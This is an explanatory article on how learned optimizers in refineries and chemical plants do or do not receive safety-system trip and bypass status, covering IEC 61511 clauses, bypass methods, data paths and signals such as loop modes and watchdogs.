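# What a learned plant optimizer is told when a safety system trips or is bypassed

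## What do a safety system and a learned optimizer each do in the same plant?

Oil refineries, gas plants and chemical works run largely under automatic control. One part of that automation, the safety instrumented system (SIS), shuts equipment down when a measurement such as pressure or liquid level reaches a dangerous value. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ones that run the plant from day to day. A much newer part, the learned optimizer, is software that chooses the plant's operating targets using a control policy or process model learned from data. Companies install it to save steam, raise throughput or keep product quality closer to specification.

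Both systems act on the same equipment, but the SIS overrides the optimizer. When the SIS closes a steam valve, the valve stays closed regardless of the optimizer's commands. Whether the optimizer receives any data about this depends on how engineers connected and configured the two systems. The same is true when a technician switches off a protective function for repair and the plant keeps running without it.

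### Three layers on one column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as product and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant with such a column as a benchmark for AI agents that respond to equipment faults. A heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and the liquid from the reactor feeds a ten-tray column that normally runs at 1.0 bar.

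The plant is hypothetical. Industry runs this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures, and Vyas and Mercangöz chose the safety limits for the benchmark without a formal hazard study. The figures help readers follow the logic but are not suitable for designing a column.

The lowest layer of control, the regulatory layer, consists of the ordinary loops that hold measurements at their setpoints, or target values. In a large plant these loops usually run in a distributed control system (DCS), a network of industrial controllers with screens for the operators. The simulated plant has eight loops, each linking one measurement to one valve or flow. When the column pressure rises above its setpoint, the column-pressure loop opens the cooling-water valve by an amount that depends on the present and accumulated error. When Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the cooling water by 3 K, the loop moved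 the valve from about 60% open to 69%, and the pressure deviated by at most 0.011 bar.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). Engineers often stack two of them. For example, a slow outer loop monitors the temperature in a reactor and supplies the setpoint for a faster inner loop, which controls the temperature of the jacket around the reactor.

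A learned optimizer acts as the outer controller for many loops at once. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places this work directly above regulatory control and calls it setpoint scheduling, which means adjusting setpoints to meet economic objectives as costs and demand change. In the simulated plant, the agent can set the column-pressure setpoint from 0.90 to 1.12 bar and the bottom-temperature setpoint from 345 to 365 K. It has no command for the steam valve, so to get more steam it has to raise the bottom-temperature setpoint, and the loop then opens the valve.

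The SIS can override both of these layers. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, defines an SIS as a system made up of sensors, a logic solver (a special-purpose industrial computer or a set of relays) and final elements such as shut-off valves (Goteti, 2020, *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*). Each protective action it performs is a safety instrumented function (SIF), which plant staff often call an "interlock". The simulated plant has eleven SIFs, and the one that guards against high column pressure has a trip point of 1.35 bar, the pressure at which it acts.

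| Column pressure | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 0.90 bar | Lowest setpoint the agent may request |
| 1.0 bar | Normal operation |
| 1.12 bar | Highest setpoint the agent may request |
| 1.28 bar | Reset becomes possible below this value |
| 1.35 bar | Trip point |

The margin between the normal operating value and the trip point is 0.35 bar. If the agent raises the setpoint to the permitted maximum, the column runs 0.23 bar from a trip. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the permitted range limits what an agent may request but does not guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits afterwards.

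Their simulator records four values for each command: the value the control loop calculated, the value after any request from the agent, the value after the safety logic, and what the valve or pump finally delivered. These records separate the requested action from the executed one. A SIF can force a valve shut while the control loop is commanding more flow. Equipment can also fail downstream of the safety logic. A vent valve that has lost most of its capacity cannot discharge its full flow even when a SIF commands it to open fully.

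### One trip, from sensor to reset

Suppose the condenser loses most of its cooling. Less vapour condenses, so the pressure rises, in the simulation at a rate proportional to the difference between the vapour reaching the top of the column and the vapour condensing there. The pressure loop opens the cooling-water valve further, but once the valve is fully open, the loop can do nothing more to lower the pressure. An alarm may warn the operator or the agent, but acknowledging it does not change conditions in the column.

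The SIF trips at 1.35 bar. It stops the fresh feed, the reactor heating, the flow out of the reactor and the steam to the column, and it fully opens the cooling water. Without steam, the column loses its main source of new vapour, while any remaining cooling continues to condense the vapour already there.

The trip is latched, meaning that the SIF holds the equipment in the tripped state until someone resets it. A reset requires an explicit request and a pressure below 1.28 bar. The 0.07 bar gap between the trip and reset points keeps the SIF from repeatedly tripping and clearing near its limit. Because the trip is latched, the steam stays off even if the pressure returns to 1.0 bar, so the pressure reading can be normal while the column is shut down.

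In the benchmark, this trip and five of the other ten end the simulated run, so the experiments don't test how an agent handles a column after a high-pressure trip. The remaining five SIFs leave the plant running, but the control system can no longer operate some of the equipment. For example, low liquid level in the reboiler, the heated vessel at the foot of the column, stops the steam and the withdrawal of liquid from the bottom while feed continues to arrive. An agent may request a reset of one of these five once the measurement has recovered, but it may not change a trip point or bypass a SIF.

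High pressure is a simple example, but a liquid inventory more commonly reaches its limit first. Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty fault scenarios with no agent and left the faults in place. Eighteen reached a trip that stops the plant, and in all eighteen a liquid inventory in the column section hit its limit before the pressure did, even when the fault was a loss of condenser cooling.

The simulation leaves out some details of real hardware. Goteti, a safety engineer at the automation company Honeywell, gives the example of a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and can withstand 5 bar. An alarm sounds at 3.5 bar so that an operator can step in. At 3.75 bar a SIF closes a shut-off valve, and at 4.0 bar a mechanical relief valve opens. The shut-off valve needs electrical power to stay open, so a power failure closes it just as a trip would. The SIF also has its own pressure transmitter, separate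 from the control loop's. Vyas and Mercangöz imitate this separation by giving their SIFs the true simulated pressure, which makes them more reliable than real SIFs, whose sensors can also fail.

A demand occurs when the process reaches a condition that requires a safety function to act. In Goteti's example, the demand comes from a failure of the ordinary pressure control, which he estimates happens once in ten years. The SIF's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that it doesn't respond. Goteti sets it at 0.01, or one failure in every hundred demands. Fewer demands or a lower PFD would mean fewer accidents.

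A SIF can also trip when there is no real demand, usually because an instrument has failed. This is called a spurious trip. In Goteti's specification for the vessel, for example, a repair timer starts if the SIF's pressure transmitter fails. If the timer runs out before anyone has fixed the transmitter, the SIF closes the valve, even if the pressure in the vessel has been normal throughout.

Technicians therefore have to repair safety devices while the plant runs, without setting off a trip. To do this they use a bypass, which is any deliberate suspension of a safety function or one of its devices. A maintenance override is a temporary bypass for testing or repairing a device during operation. Goteti lists how to bypass an input and how to reset after a trip among the questions that the written specification of a SIF has to answer. A trip and a maintenance override look very different from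 the control room. A trip stops flows and shows up in a dozen measurements within minutes. Under a maintenance override, the valves respond to commands and the readings are normal, and the only change is in how the safety system would respond if the pressure rose.

### Kinds of learned optimizer

The systems that now write setpoints in plants differ in what they learned and in when they do their calculating.

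A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the current state of the process and outputs an action. Bloor and colleagues write the problem as a search for the policy that minimizes the expected sum of costs over time, such as energy use or distance from a target. The next state depends on the present state *x* and the action *u* through a probability *p*(next state | *x*, *u*). The policy improves by trial and error, normally in a simulator, until its actions keep the total cost low. Here *u* is the action the plant receives, so if a SIF replaces the policy's action on the way, the next state depends on the replacement.

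Big West Oil uses a policy of this sort on a distillation column called a debutaniser at its refinery in Utah. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit, which supplied the software, describe the project in the refining trade journal PTQ (2025). The column was too small for its duty and ran almost constantly near the point of flooding, where liquid backs up inside and separation breaks down. Imubit trained a neural network on the refinery's operating history to serve as a simulator, then trained the controller in it over hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. The controller adjusts two variables, the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the returning reflux, within constraints that users define. Legrande and McCloud report a 2% gain in throughput. Their account comes from the vendor and the customer, but it is unusually clear about what the software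 may adjust.

In *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control*, Buenemann explains for Imubit that the company's controllers write setpoints to the DCS, or to existing control software above it, within limits that plant engineers set. They read and write at intervals of one minute to an hour. If an instrument or a handle drops out of service unexpectedly, the controller switches itself off and control returns automatically to the regulatory layer or the operator, which control engineers call shedding. Buenemann discusses outages in general and does not mention safety trips, so it is unclear whether a trip counts as an outage.

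At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which built the agents for the oil company Aramco, reports 10% to 15% less use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep using its safety functions. The announcement does not list the variables the agents may change.

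An older Yokogawa system works a level lower and moves valves directly. At a Japanese plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification column about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning policy took over in 2022 and was still controlling the valves in 2026, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Fixed rules limit the policy's actions, the plant's interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS control. In an interview for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recalled that operators at first telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

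Model predictive control, a decades-old method, calculates control actions while the plant runs. At each step the controller uses a model to predict how the process will respond, works out the best sequence of future actions, applies only the first, and starts again from new measurements. In *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control of Chemical Processes*, Xiao and Wu (2025) describe a version in which a neural network trained on data replaces the hand-built model, because the physics of many chemical processes is too poorly understood to write down accurately. They say the obstacles to industrial use include the difficulty of analysing a black-box network, the supply of data, and integration with existing controllers.

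A language-model agent reads measurements, alarms and plant documents as text and replies with commands. The agents that Vyas and Mercangöz tested can give up to three commands per decision, chosen from a short list: change one of the eight setpoints, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate certain auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. Software checks the form and range of every command before it goes any further. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) argue in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* that general-purpose language models do poorly on specialised tasks partly because it is hard to give them narrow context and limit what they are supposed to do, which is a reason to keep the list short.

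The use of AI agents in industrial control rooms is at an earlier stage. Honeywell (2026) demonstrated a platform at the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi in which AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell calls the demonstration a proof of concept and does not specify in its announcement the type of model or which controls the agents may move.

Some learned systems only make recommendations to operators. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, Evonik uses models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to recommend efficient operating points. It reported in November 2026 that steam consumption per unit of product had fallen by about 6% in the first applications. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and an operator, who will normally know if the unit has tripped, decides whether to follow them. In a closed-loop system, the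 software's output goes straight to the controls without an operator's review, so the software has to receive the trip status as data.

### The controller's picture of the process

Any controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the plant's state and of how the plant responds to commands, and that model can be wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this idea central to systems safety engineering, which treats accidents as failures of control as well as failures of parts. Feedback keeps the model current. When feedback is false or missing, the controller issues commands that don't suit the plant's actual state. One of the faults in the Vyas and Mercangöz benchmark is a reactor-pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The control loop, working as designed, closes down the gas vent to bring the reading back up to the normal 3.0 bar, which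 would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar. A SIF that measures the true pressure would intervene at 4.00 bar. A learned optimizer can also have a wrong model, even with every sensor healthy, if it lacks a status signal, meaning data on whether each safety function is healthy, tripped, bypassed or degraded. After a trip, its model still includes a steam valve that opens on command. During a bypass, its operating limits still depend on a protective function that someone has switched off.

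## Who has to be told when a safety function trips or is bypassed?

IEC 61511, the standard that defines an SIS, requires plants to make trips and bypasses visible to operators. Its clauses on interfaces and bypasses do not require plants to send the same status to an optimizer or other supervisory software. A company may still find that it needs such a signal when it does the hazard analysis the standard also requires, because a control system working from wrong information can cause a hazard.

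The current text of IEC 61511 Part 1, which holds the requirements, is the second edition, from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. The pack that IEC (2026) sells as "IEC 61511:2026" contains this same text of Part 1, despite its date. A committee is drafting a successor. The 2003 edition is free to read as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), so readers can check what has changed since then.

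Regulators use the standard, although it is not a law. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees major hazard sites. Its guide for inspectors, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, treats the British version of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice.

### What operators must be able to see

Under clause 11.7.2.4, SIS status information critical to maintaining a SIF "shall be available as part of the operator interface". The clause then lists eight things that this information "may include". Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has sat on the American committee for the standard since 1994, reads out and discusses each clause in its *Functional Safety Podcast*.

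| Item in the list | Example |
|---|---|
| Position of the process in its sequence | Start-up, shutdown or step five of a batch |
| Protective action by the SIS | High pressure has closed the steam valve |
| Bypass of a protective function | A technician has suspended a SIF to repair its transmitter |
| Automatic response to a fault, such as degraded voting | Three voting transmitters have become two |
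| State of sensors and final elements | A shut-off valve is in its tripped position |
| Loss of energy that affects safety | A valve that needs power to trip has lost its supply |
| Results of diagnostics | A self-test has found a fault in the logic solver |
| Failure of environmental conditioning | The cooling for the SIS cabinet has stopped |

Degraded voting is the least obvious of these. A SIF may have three pressure transmitters and trip when any two of them read high, so one faulty transmitter can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If a transmitter fails and the logic solver stops counting it, the SIF may need both remaining transmitters to read high. It still works, but one more fault could keep it from tripping.

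In the Kenexis episode on operator interfaces, Marszal argues that the whole clause is advice, because a simple panel of lamps can't display everything on the list. That is a fair reading of the list, which uses "may", but it is less convincing for the preceding sentence, which uses "shall". A bypassed SIF cannot perform its function, so its bypass status seems clearly critical to maintaining it.

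The 2003 edition has almost the same list. It also requires plants to use an alarm, an operating procedure or both to alert the operator when any part of the SIS is bypassed.

Most plants show SIS status on the ordinary DCS screens. The SIS sends its data to the basic process control system (the standard's name for the regulatory layer), which passes them to the display. Some plants instead have lamps and switches in the field or the control room, and others have a screen mounted on the SIS cabinet. Kenexis also reports growing use of a separate SIS computer in the shift supervisor's office, where anyone who wants a bypass has to go to request one.

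### Conditions on a bypass

Clause 11.7.2.2 requires designers to minimize the need for bypasses while hazards are present. Marszal gives the example of a SIF that stops a pump when its flow is too low. A stopped pump has no flow, so the SIF would also prevent it from starting. Operators used to bypass the SIF, start the pump and then try to remember to remove the bypass. Marszal prefers logic that suspends the SIF automatically after the pump has stopped and rearms it once the flow has recovered for a set time. If there is still no flow after 30 or 40 seconds, the logic stops the pump again. Operators can then no longer forget to remove the bypass, but a SIF can go in and out of bypass without anyone requesting it.

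When people set bypasses by hand, clause 11.7.2.3 requires protection against unauthorized use, for example by key locks or passwords together with management controls. Operators often request a bypass from a DCS screen, so a fault in the DCS could in principle disable a SIF. Kenexis describes two common defences. In the first, the SIS accepts a bypass request only if someone has turned a key switch wired directly to it. In the second, the SIS sends a confirmation request back to the DCS and suspends the function only after it receives confirmation. The key switch is easy to defeat. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal complains of plants where someone turned the switch to "enable" during commissioning in 1985 and never turned it back.

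Derbyshire (2016) points out in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that the second edition added two duties. Clause 11.8.4 requires a company to define the maximum time the SIS may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the process runs, and clause 11.8.5 requires compensating measures during that time.

The time limit comes from the PFD calculation. Engineers assume a repair time and, if they test the device while the plant runs, a test duration. The SIF meets its target only if actual repairs and tests take no longer than assumed. A common assumption for repair time is 72 hours. According to Marszal in the Kenexis episode on time limits, this figure comes from the case of a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and has to wait for Monday's day shift. A note to clause 11.7.2.3 suggests that companies consider enforcing time limits and capping the number of simultaneous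 bypasses. Marszal warns against enforcing the limit with a timer that shuts down the plant, because he thinks people on site would hate the engineer responsible.

A compensating measure can be another device that does the same job. If there isn't one, a person usually has to stand in for the SIF. That person needs written instructions on which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. The company also has to check that the person could respond before the process becomes dangerous. Marszal's checklist for these measures includes who needs to be informed.

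Forcing, which means fixing a signal inside the logic solver regardless of the real input, has stricter rules. For instance, if a technician forced a level reading to 50%, it would stay there even while the vessel overflowed. Clause 11.8.6 prohibits forcing as part of the SIS program or operating procedures. It allows forcing for maintenance while the SIS is in service only if written procedures and access security are in place and the forcing is announced or sets off an alarm.

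Engineers have to settle much of this before they build the system. Clause 10.3.2 lists what the safety requirements specification, the document that defines what each SIF must do, has to cover. According to Kenexis, the list includes restart after a trip, interfaces with other systems, and bypasses.

A permanent override does not fit these rules, because they all assume that the bypass will end. Marszal treats even a short bypass as a temporary change under management of change, the procedure by which a company reviews and approves alterations to a plant. Someone requests the bypass, assesses the risk, lists the compensating measures, obtains approvals and closes the record when the function is back in service. Kenexis sells software for this procedure, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. If the override of a whole SIF is permanent, nobody can close the record, and the PFD is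 1 whatever the design calculation gave. The company has in effect removed the SIF, so it has to treat the override as a design modification, which the standard covers separately in clause 17. It has to go back to the hazard analysis and either show that the plant can do without the SIF or put something else in its place.

### Is there a duty to inform software?

The clauses on status and bypass refer to "the operator", which in practice means a person. A plant can comply with a panel of lamps, which an optimizer cannot read. The rule on forcing is even looser. Marszal remarks that a technician could arguably satisfy "announced" by walking into the control room and telling the operator, although Marszal would expect a work order as well. In the 2003 text, maintenance staff also receive diagnostics, voting and fault-handling data through a separate interface with access protection.

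Neither the 2003 nor the 2016 edition specifies which data should pass between the SIS and other machines, or what the receiving software should do with them. The 2003 edition states that the SIS "shall be able to communicate with the BPCS and peripherals" (the BPCS is the basic process control system) without affecting any SIF. On that wording, every SIS needs a data link. The 2016 edition makes the link optional, since clause 11.7.4.2 begins with "when the SIS is able to communicate".

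These clauses are meant to protect the SIS from everything connected to it. In his Kenexis episode on communication, Marszal worries that a cosmic ray could flip the bit in the DCS's memory that holds a bypass command. The link would then copy the error into the SIS, which would disable a SIF. The interface clauses do not deal with the separate problem of an optimizer that is never told of a trip.

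Other parts of the standard give a better basis for a duty. Clause 10.3.5, as Derbyshire summarizes it, now requires the specification of the SIS program to cover communication interfaces, including the validity of data that the SIS receives and transmits. If an optimizer depends on a trip signal from the SIS, engineers would have to specify how that signal stays valid. But the clause doesn't require a company to build such a link, and covers only the quality of one that the company has decided to build.

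Hazard analysis provides a stronger argument. The control system enters the analysis early, in the risk-assessment clauses that Kenexis discusses. Under the standard, it counts as a possible cause of accidents as well as a protection against them. Under clause 9.3.4, if a control system failure creates the demand, a company may count at most one protective layer in that system against the resulting accident. Goteti's pressure-control failure creates a demand of this kind. An optimizer that writes setpoints to the control system can contribute to such failures, so the people analysing the plant have good reason to ask what it would do after a trip it had no data about.

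If the hazard analysis finds something dangerous, the company has to reduce the risk, and sending the trip status to the optimizer is only one way to do that. The company could also install fixed logic that disconnects the optimizer whenever the SIS acts, or write a procedure for the operator to switch the optimizer off, though this relies on the operator remembering to do so in the middle of a shutdown.

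HSE expects management of change even for safety functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, and includes control of access to software functions. Installing an optimizer, or widening the range of setpoints it may choose, is a natural time to decide what it should receive from the SIS. The second edition of IEC 61511 also requires plans for abnormal operation and for responding to faults, according to Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*. A company could write the optimizer into those plans, or add the engineer responsible for it to the list of people to inform about a bypass, though these requirements mention neither step.

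### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries issued joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, led the work. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It addresses systems like the learned optimizer more directly than IEC 61511 does, and lists "safety-process bypasses" among the risks of introducing AI.

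Most of the advice concerns what people should know about the AI and how they can take over from it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, limiting its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds for a return to non-AI control. They say functional safety procedures should cover the AI's failure states, including ways to bypass or replace it. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their recommendations do not include giving the AI the safety system's trip or bypass status.

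The agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, which could still lead a company to tell its optimizer about a trip or bypass. A trip is an obvious candidate for triggering such a mechanism, although the agencies' own example is AI output that falls below performance and safety thresholds. A bypass is a less obvious trigger, since the optimizer may be working well at the time.

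US process safety rules and the EU AI Act apply separately from both documents, so a company would have to check whether they impose additional duties.

The safety standards have so far dealt mainly with AI inside the safety system. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 allows a company to use a general-purpose logic solver for moderately demanding safety functions based on the solver's past record, provided that, among other conditions, it "does not use artificial intelligence". IEC's draft third edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The standard still covers safety-related systems, so an optimizer that only chooses setpoints may well fall outside it.

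## How does the status reach the optimizer, and where can it be lost?

When the simulated column's high-pressure SIF trips, a value in the logic solver's memory changes from 0 to 1. In a real plant, a gateway would typically read that value from the SIS, the DCS would read it from the gateway, a data server would read it from the DCS, and a learned optimizer would read it from the server. Even when the SIS works correctly, the optimizer can receive an old value, a wrong one or none.

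A study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates communication failures, in which a message gets lost, from information failures, in which a message looks valid but is wrong. Software can check for missing data fairly easily, but information failures are harder to catch, and most errors on the path to the optimizer are of this kind.

### From the logic solver to the optimizer

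A logic solver often records bypasses by sensor, but an optimizer needs to know which protective function (SIF) is out. Kenexis, for example, usually lets operators bypass only the inputs of an SIS. The record then shows a bypassed pressure transmitter. If a SIF relies on that transmitter alone, it can no longer trip. If the transmitter is one of three that vote, the SIF still works but tolerates fewer faults. If two SIFs share the transmitter, the bypass affects both.

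*Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Schwencer, 1984), an NRC letter to the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana, describes this problem. When someone there bypassed part of the standby cooling-water system, the control room got no automatic signal that the emergency diesel generator cooled by that water was affected too. Criteria attached to the letter describe working out a system's status from its components as especially prone to human error. It is safer for engineers to build this step into the SIS or DCS logic once than to leave it to every person or program that reads the data.

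The status next passes through a gateway, which often uses Modbus, an industrial protocol in which each value has a numeric address but no name, timestamp or quality flag. An engineer has to record in a table that, say, bit 3 of register 112 is the column's high-pressure trip. If the entry is missing, the trip status never leaves the SIS. If the entry is off by one, the optimizer receives the state of a different SIF. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009), a guide for reviewers of nuclear plant designs, lists a similar error among credible faults, in which a message appears valid but has data in the wrong places.

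Engineers can shorten the table by combining many SIFs into one summary bit, but this discards most of what an optimizer could use. In the benchmark by Vyas and Mercangöz, the SIF for high reactor temperature stops the reactor heating and starts emergency cooling, but the column keeps running. The SIF for high column pressure also stops the feed, the reactor outlet and the steam. A bit that is set when any SIF trips doesn't show which setpoints still have any effect, and it stays at 1 when a second SIF trips.

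The main danger in the DCS is a broken link to the SIS. Kenexis recommends that the SIS keep its bypasses unchanged when the link fails, and that the failure set off an alarm. Operators can still cancel every bypass with the key switch that enables them, but the DCS may go on showing the bypasses as active because its last update came before anyone turned the key. Engineers can prevent this by programming the DCS to mark the status as unknown once updates stop.

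The data server makes DCS values available to other software, usually with a timestamp and a quality flag, but both can be misleading. If the gateway keeps repeating the last number it received, the server may stamp that number with the current time and mark it "good". On Foundation Fieldbus, a digital network for field instruments, a function block in manual mode also labels its output "good", even though a technician typed in the value, according to Instrumentation Tools' *Foundation Fieldbus function block Modes*.

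Many plants also use a historian, a database of past measurements, and some optimizers read from it. A historian that supplies ten-minute averages turns a two-minute trip into 0.2. If the optimizer's software rounds this to a whole number, the optimizer receives 0, as if there had been no trip.

In the worst case, the total delay is roughly the sum of the intervals at which each system reads from the one before it. Suppose the gateway and the DCS each update every second, the historian every minute and the optimizer every five minutes. A trip could then take just over six minutes to reach the optimizer, and an operator could set and remove a short bypass without the optimizer ever receiving it. Some of Imubit's controllers run only once an hour. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that cloud connections can add delay. Vyas and Mercangöz's results don't account for these delays, because their simulator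 pauses the simulated plant while the agent decides.

Even a status that arrives on time may not reach the part of the software that needs it. In the benchmark, a statistical monitor decides when to call the agent. Its 42 inputs are 34 process measurements and the outputs of the eight control loops, so it receives no SIF states. The monitor must find abnormal readings in three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart, before the agent makes a decision. Some of the software that checks the agent's proposals does receive SIF states, but it runs only after the agent has drafted its plan.

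### Bypasses that produce no signal

All of this assumes that the SIS has a status to send, which depends on the bypass method. Instrumentation Tools, a training website for instrument engineers, compares the usual methods.

| Method | What the SIS records | What operators can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wire jumper at the sensor or at a terminal | Nothing | Only paper permits and tags |
| Selector switch in the input wiring | Nothing, unless the switch has its own input to the SIS | The position of the switch |
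| Forced value in the logic solver | The force, on the engineering workstation | No direct indication |
| Maintenance override in the SIS program | Sensor, time and state | An alarm and a display |

The hardest case is a jumper, a piece of wire that a technician connects across a switch's two terminals. A pressure switch in a safety circuit normally keeps its contact closed and opens it when the pressure is too high, so that a broken wire also causes a trip. The jumper makes the contact look permanently closed, so the SIS reads "normal" at any pressure and every downstream copy of that status is also wrong. Software could compare the switch with the control system's pressure transmitter, but the two would disagree only after the pressure had passed the trip point, when the SIF should act.

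Instrumentation Tools considers jumpers the riskiest method and writes that plants have largely abandoned them. Jumpers work mainly on switches, since a transmitter's varying signal is harder to imitate. But wiring errors have disabled protection even at closely regulated sites. NRC's *Use of Lifted Leads and Jumpers During Maintenance or Surveillance Testing* (1984) describes how staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California disconnected wires for a test and didn't reconnect them. This disabled one of the tripping devices on four of the eight breakers that shut down the reactor. The test ended on 16 February 1984, and staff found the error on 27 February, during a different test. At Sequoyah in Tennessee, a mistake in a written procedure led staff to fit jumpers that defeated both automatic trip channels. Both reactors were already shut down.

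A plant that still uses jumpers can ask staff to enter each one by hand in a list that the optimizer reads. However, according to Schwencer's letter, NRC staff had found manually updated status systems very susceptible to error. A better remedy, suggested in the NRC notice, is to install permanent test switches that show in the control room when someone is using them. The SIS or DCS then has a signal it can pass to the optimizer.

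### What an optimizer can infer from commands

Without any explicit status, an optimizer might still detect a trip by comparing what the control system requested with what happened. The four stages that Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator records for each command show how far this can go. They form a chain, in which each *u* is the command to one valve or pump:

*u*(BPCS) → *u*(sup) → *u*(SIS) → *u*(act)

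The regulatory request, *u*(BPCS), comes from the ordinary control loop. The supervisory request, *u*(sup), also includes anything the agent requests. The safety-arbitrated command, *u*(SIS), depends on *u*(sup) and on *q*, the set of currently tripped SIFs. The actual plant input, *u*(act), depends on *u*(SIS) and on *f*, the faults in the equipment.

For example, a reactor's heating valve normally runs at 61%. Low liquid level in the reactor trips a SIF that stops the heating and the flow of liquid out of the reactor. As the reactor cools, the temperature loop keeps increasing its heating demand. Apart from the 61%, the figures below are illustrative.

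| Situation | Regulatory request | Supervisory request | Safety-arbitrated command | Actual plant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| SIF has stopped the heating | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Valve has stuck shut | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SIF is bypassed | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

An optimizer that receives only the regulatory request has weak evidence of a trip, since a high output could also mean cold feed or a fouled heater. The supervisory request also shows whether the optimizer's own command got through, but not what the safety logic did. The actual input shows that no heat is arriving, but not why. The best evidence of a trip is a gap between the supervisory request and the safety-arbitrated command. A gap between the safety-arbitrated command and the actual input suggests broken equipment.

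Even the best comparison can miss a trip. If the condenser fails, the pressure loop will probably have opened the cooling water fully before the SIF does the same, so the cooling-water commands agree throughout the trip. The optimizer would have to check the steam valve as well. A gap between commands also doesn't identify which SIF tripped, because ten of the benchmark's eleven SIFs stop the reactor heating.

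When a SIF is healthy and the process is within limits, *q* is empty and the safety logic passes the command through unchanged. The same thing happens when the SIF is bypassed, so an optimizer cannot detect a bypass by comparing commands at any stage. It can learn of one only from an explicit status signal.

Real plants rarely record all four values. An SIS often acts through a separate shut-off valve and doesn't change the command to the control valve. The control valve's position signal can then read 100% open while the shut-off valve upstream blocks all flow.

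### Signals the control system already has

A DCS carries some of the missing information in signals that engineers created for other purposes, such as the mode of each loop. In automatic mode, a loop follows a setpoint from the operator. In cascade mode, it takes its setpoint from another controller, which may be the optimizer. In manual mode, its output stays where a person set it. Foundation Fieldbus also has an "initialization manual" mode, in which the block holds its last output because the path to the valve is incomplete, and a "local override" mode for detected faults. If engineers program the DCS to take a loop out of cascade when a SIF trips, the optimizer can detect from the mode that its setpoint no longer has any effect. The mode doesn't identify the trip as the cause, because operators also switch loops to manual for many other reasons.

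Output tracking makes a loop's output follow some other value, such as the true valve position, while the loop isn't in control. This prevents a jump when the loop takes over again. Vyas and Mercangöz prevent the jump on a switch from manual to automatic by setting the loop's integral term to *I* = *u*(manual) − *b* − *K·e*, where *b* is the loop's normal output, *K* its gain and *e* the current error, so that the first automatic output equals the last manual one. A flag showing that tracking is active would let an optimizer detect that something else is driving the valve, but not every device provides one. Honeywell's SLG 700 level transmitter doesn't support the flag, although its manual lists it.

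A saturation flag shows that a loop's output has reached its limit. Most controllers also stop adding to the integral term then, to prevent a long overshoot later. The flag can be slow to appear after a trip. The benchmark's heating loop has a gain of 0.030 per kelvin and an integral time of 0.12 hours. If a SIF cuts the heating and the temperature stays 5 K below its setpoint, the proportional term raises the output from 61% to 76% at once, and the integral term then adds about 2 percentage points a minute. The output takes nearly 12 minutes to reach 100%, plus the time the reactor takes to cool by 5 K.

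Some control systems can show why a valve isn't responding. ABB's interlock viewer lists the conditions acting on a motor or valve and colors each one green if it is met and red if it isn't. The display is for people, but engineers could also send the underlying values to an optimizer.

A watchdog is a timer that checks whether software is still running. The optimizer adds 1 to a counter in the DCS at every cycle, and if the counter stops changing for too long, the DCS sheds the optimizer. This protects against a crash but not against an optimizer that is running normally on old data, because the counter keeps rising. To detect old data, the plant needs a second counter, sent from the SIS to the optimizer. The logic solver has to generate this counter and send it by the same route as the status. A counter generated in the gateway would keep rising after the gateway had lost contact with the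 SIS.

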